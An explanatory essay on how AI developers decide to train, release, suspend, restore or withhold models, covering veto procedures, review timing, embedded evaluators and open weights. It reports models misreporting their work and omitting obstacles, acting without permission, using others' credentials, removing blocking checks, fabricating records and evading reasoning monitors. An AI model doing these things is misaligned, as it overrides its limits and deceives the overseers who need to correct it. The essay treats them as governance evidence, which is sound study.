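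A developer can also decide to keep a model internal permanently. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed doing this with some future models. Anthropic told Axios that this wouldn't eliminate the risks. It would protect the public from the models, but a misbehaving model would still have access to the company's source code and messages.

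### Permission to keep training

Guidelines OpenAI proposed on 28 September would add a review before any large reinforcement-learning run starts or continues. Two years earlier, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, as well as to release. OpenAI's guidelines would require its staff to write that explanation down.

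In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes a procedure that starts with the training team documenting how it will shape the model's behaviour, contain it and monitor it. A colleague then looks for flaws in the team's argument and estimates the risk separately in a "dissent report", to which the team has to respond. The documents then go to a group of senior leaders that includes a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run.

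Suppose any one of three leaders can veto a training run, and each judges correctly 65% of the time, independently of the others. An unsafe run then goes ahead 4% of the time, but a safe one goes ahead only 27% of the time. Real leaders will agree more often than this because they read the same documents. Such a strict rule is easier to accept for training than for a routine release, because the team can save a copy of the model and continue from it if the veto turns out to be a mistake. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all.

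The guidelines also set conditions for reversing an approval. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, the company must immediately begin pausing every affected run. Suppose the safety case for training Alder relies on the virtual machine being hard to escape, and a researcher finds a flaw in the virtual machine. The team can't easily argue that the flaw is unimportant, because it wrote in the safety case that the run depends on the virtual machine. A run also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

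By November, Control Room required an approved safety justification for every research task in which a model acts as an agent. But the September guidelines don't cover internal or external use, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. Thezvi thinks that fully implementing them would be a big improvement but still wouldn't amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He is wary of relying on a list of the remaining risks, and he would count a model's attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Counting these attempts would take little effort and give reviewers many more cases to learn from.

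### Reviewing by the calendar or by the model

Anthropic's Risk Reports appear every three to six months. Williams and Freund explain that the reports cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that Anthropic thinks add significant risk.

If a new model comes out every seven weeks, a six-month reporting interval will include three or four. A model released the day after a report could go uncovered for almost six months, and its successor may have replaced it by then. A review triggered by each new model avoids this gap but misses changes between releases, such as better scaffolding or a jailbreak that spreads among criminals. It also tends to cover one model at a time, while a periodic report can consider the risk from all of them together.

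A trigger can also fail when models improve in small steps. Suppose Alder's maker fully reviews any model that is at least 25% more capable than the one before. Five updates of 8% each would never trigger a review, although together they make the model 47% more capable (1.08⁵ ≈ 1.47). The company can avoid this by comparing each update with the last fully reviewed model. The third update would then trigger a review (1.08³ ≈ 1.26).

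It is probably best to review a choice on a fixed date, and sooner if certain events occur. Anthropic and OpenAI both have similar arrangements. In May 2026, Anthropic refined its rules for updating its assessment of a single model between reports. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models under EU rules. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration increases the risk.

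Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required an independent reviewer to examine a report only if Anthropic had redacted it significantly and the model was "highly capable", which Williams and Freund call a very high bar. Anthropic itself judged whether both conditions applied. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request a review too, so the decision no longer belongs only to management. An outsider also checks once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, although a company can follow every procedure and still underestimate a risk.

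Regular reports are less useful if no finding could force a change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that all the developers it assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions. This vagueness leaves a company free to adapt, but it also lets the company report every six months that the risk from Alder is "acceptable" without saying what would make it unacceptable.

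### GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Fable 5

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but abandoned the release in late September. Thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

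The decision was fairly easy to reverse, since no customer had the model yet and OpenAI had released its predecessor less than a month before. OpenAI also kept the underlying model for further training. Altman called the cancellation a normal part of business, because users wouldn't have liked the model. He may be right, but if so, the case is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a popular model that testers thought was dangerous.

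Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that it resembled GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It resisted jailbreaks less well at first, so OpenAI adjusted its refusals.

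Leaving out obstacles resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. The new model may well do it less often or less seriously but, as with GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, outsiders can't check this without a standard that OpenAI published beforehand.

A release can be reversed after launch. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and a suspension then interrupted access for about 18 days. Withdrawing a model after launch is harder on customers, because a business that has built the model into its product has to find a substitute or stop offering the product.

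### Bringing a suspended model back

A developer that suspends a model's use also has to decide what evidence should end the suspension. OpenAI faced this decision in July 2026 with the model for long-running tasks whose internal use it had paused. It wrote new tests, trained the model to keep following instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that could pause a session and alert the user. It then replayed the situations in which the model had misbehaved. According to the newsletter Subtle Reality Shift, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be low in severity.

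The replays are good evidence that OpenAI had dealt with the old failures, but they can't show much about new ones. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi argues that a developer that patches one problem after another is "sitting on a time bomb". Each patch removes a visible failure but may leave the tendency that caused it.

OpenAI's best answer to this is to search for failures it hasn't seen. It gives "auditor agents" a lot of computing power to provoke misconduct, and they change the task or the surroundings after each attempt. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and making up records to replace lost ones. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into permanent tests. After a suspension, Alder's maker could rerun the attack that caused it, give auditors a few days to look for other attacks, and restore Alder to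 its 300 vetted customers first.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Anthropic and Altman promised in September 2026 to have embedded evaluators. If a company's staff missed a reason to reverse a decision, or preferred not to mention it, these evaluators could find it. OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower than what Altman promised.

METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but thezvi points out that it had proposed a broader survey, as OpenAI acknowledges. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models used only inside the company. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's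 researchers, an arrangement thezvi compares to contract work.

At one release every seven weeks, OpenAI could release two more models during Apollo's four-month assessment. Findings about how OpenAI trains its models would still apply to later ones, but a warning about a particular model might arrive after OpenAI has replaced that model.

None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and none has access to Slack, where employees talk to one another. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which reproduces an NPR report. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

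Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. The three may hold a grudge, but they had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face investigation and knew what outsiders could see.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out procedures for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. A follow-up by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would examine how test results affect release decisions. It would be the most useful of these projects for learning whether OpenAI changes its decisions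 when the evidence changes.

Informal conversations matter here because an evaluator who saw only test results and documents would probably have missed the testers' unease about the GPT-4o update.

### When the company can't take the model back

In October 2026 a UK parliamentary committee asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they would do if British intelligence agencies or the AI Security Institute warned them that a model was dangerous. Anthropic's representative said the company would withdraw the model if the evidence was convincing. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said it could pause training or withhold the model if OpenAI controlled it. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, both companies said they don't always control a model when another firm hosts it.

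Alder's maker can deal with some of this before it lets a cloud company host Alder. It can require a way to suspend the model, agree with the host on how quickly the host must act on a warning, and practise a suspension together. It would also need the host to pass on signs of misuse, since the gang might open its account with the host.

Once anyone can download a model's weights, no contract can recall them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models, addressed this problem in a policy of December 2026. Most of the measures in any such policy have to take effect before the weights are published.

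A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can delay the decision. Alder's maker could offer the model only through its own servers for six months, watch how people misuse it, and then decide whether to publish. If it publishes the weights and later finds that Alder can break into hospital systems, it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. It would have to warn the hospitals and help them repair their software before the gang attacks.
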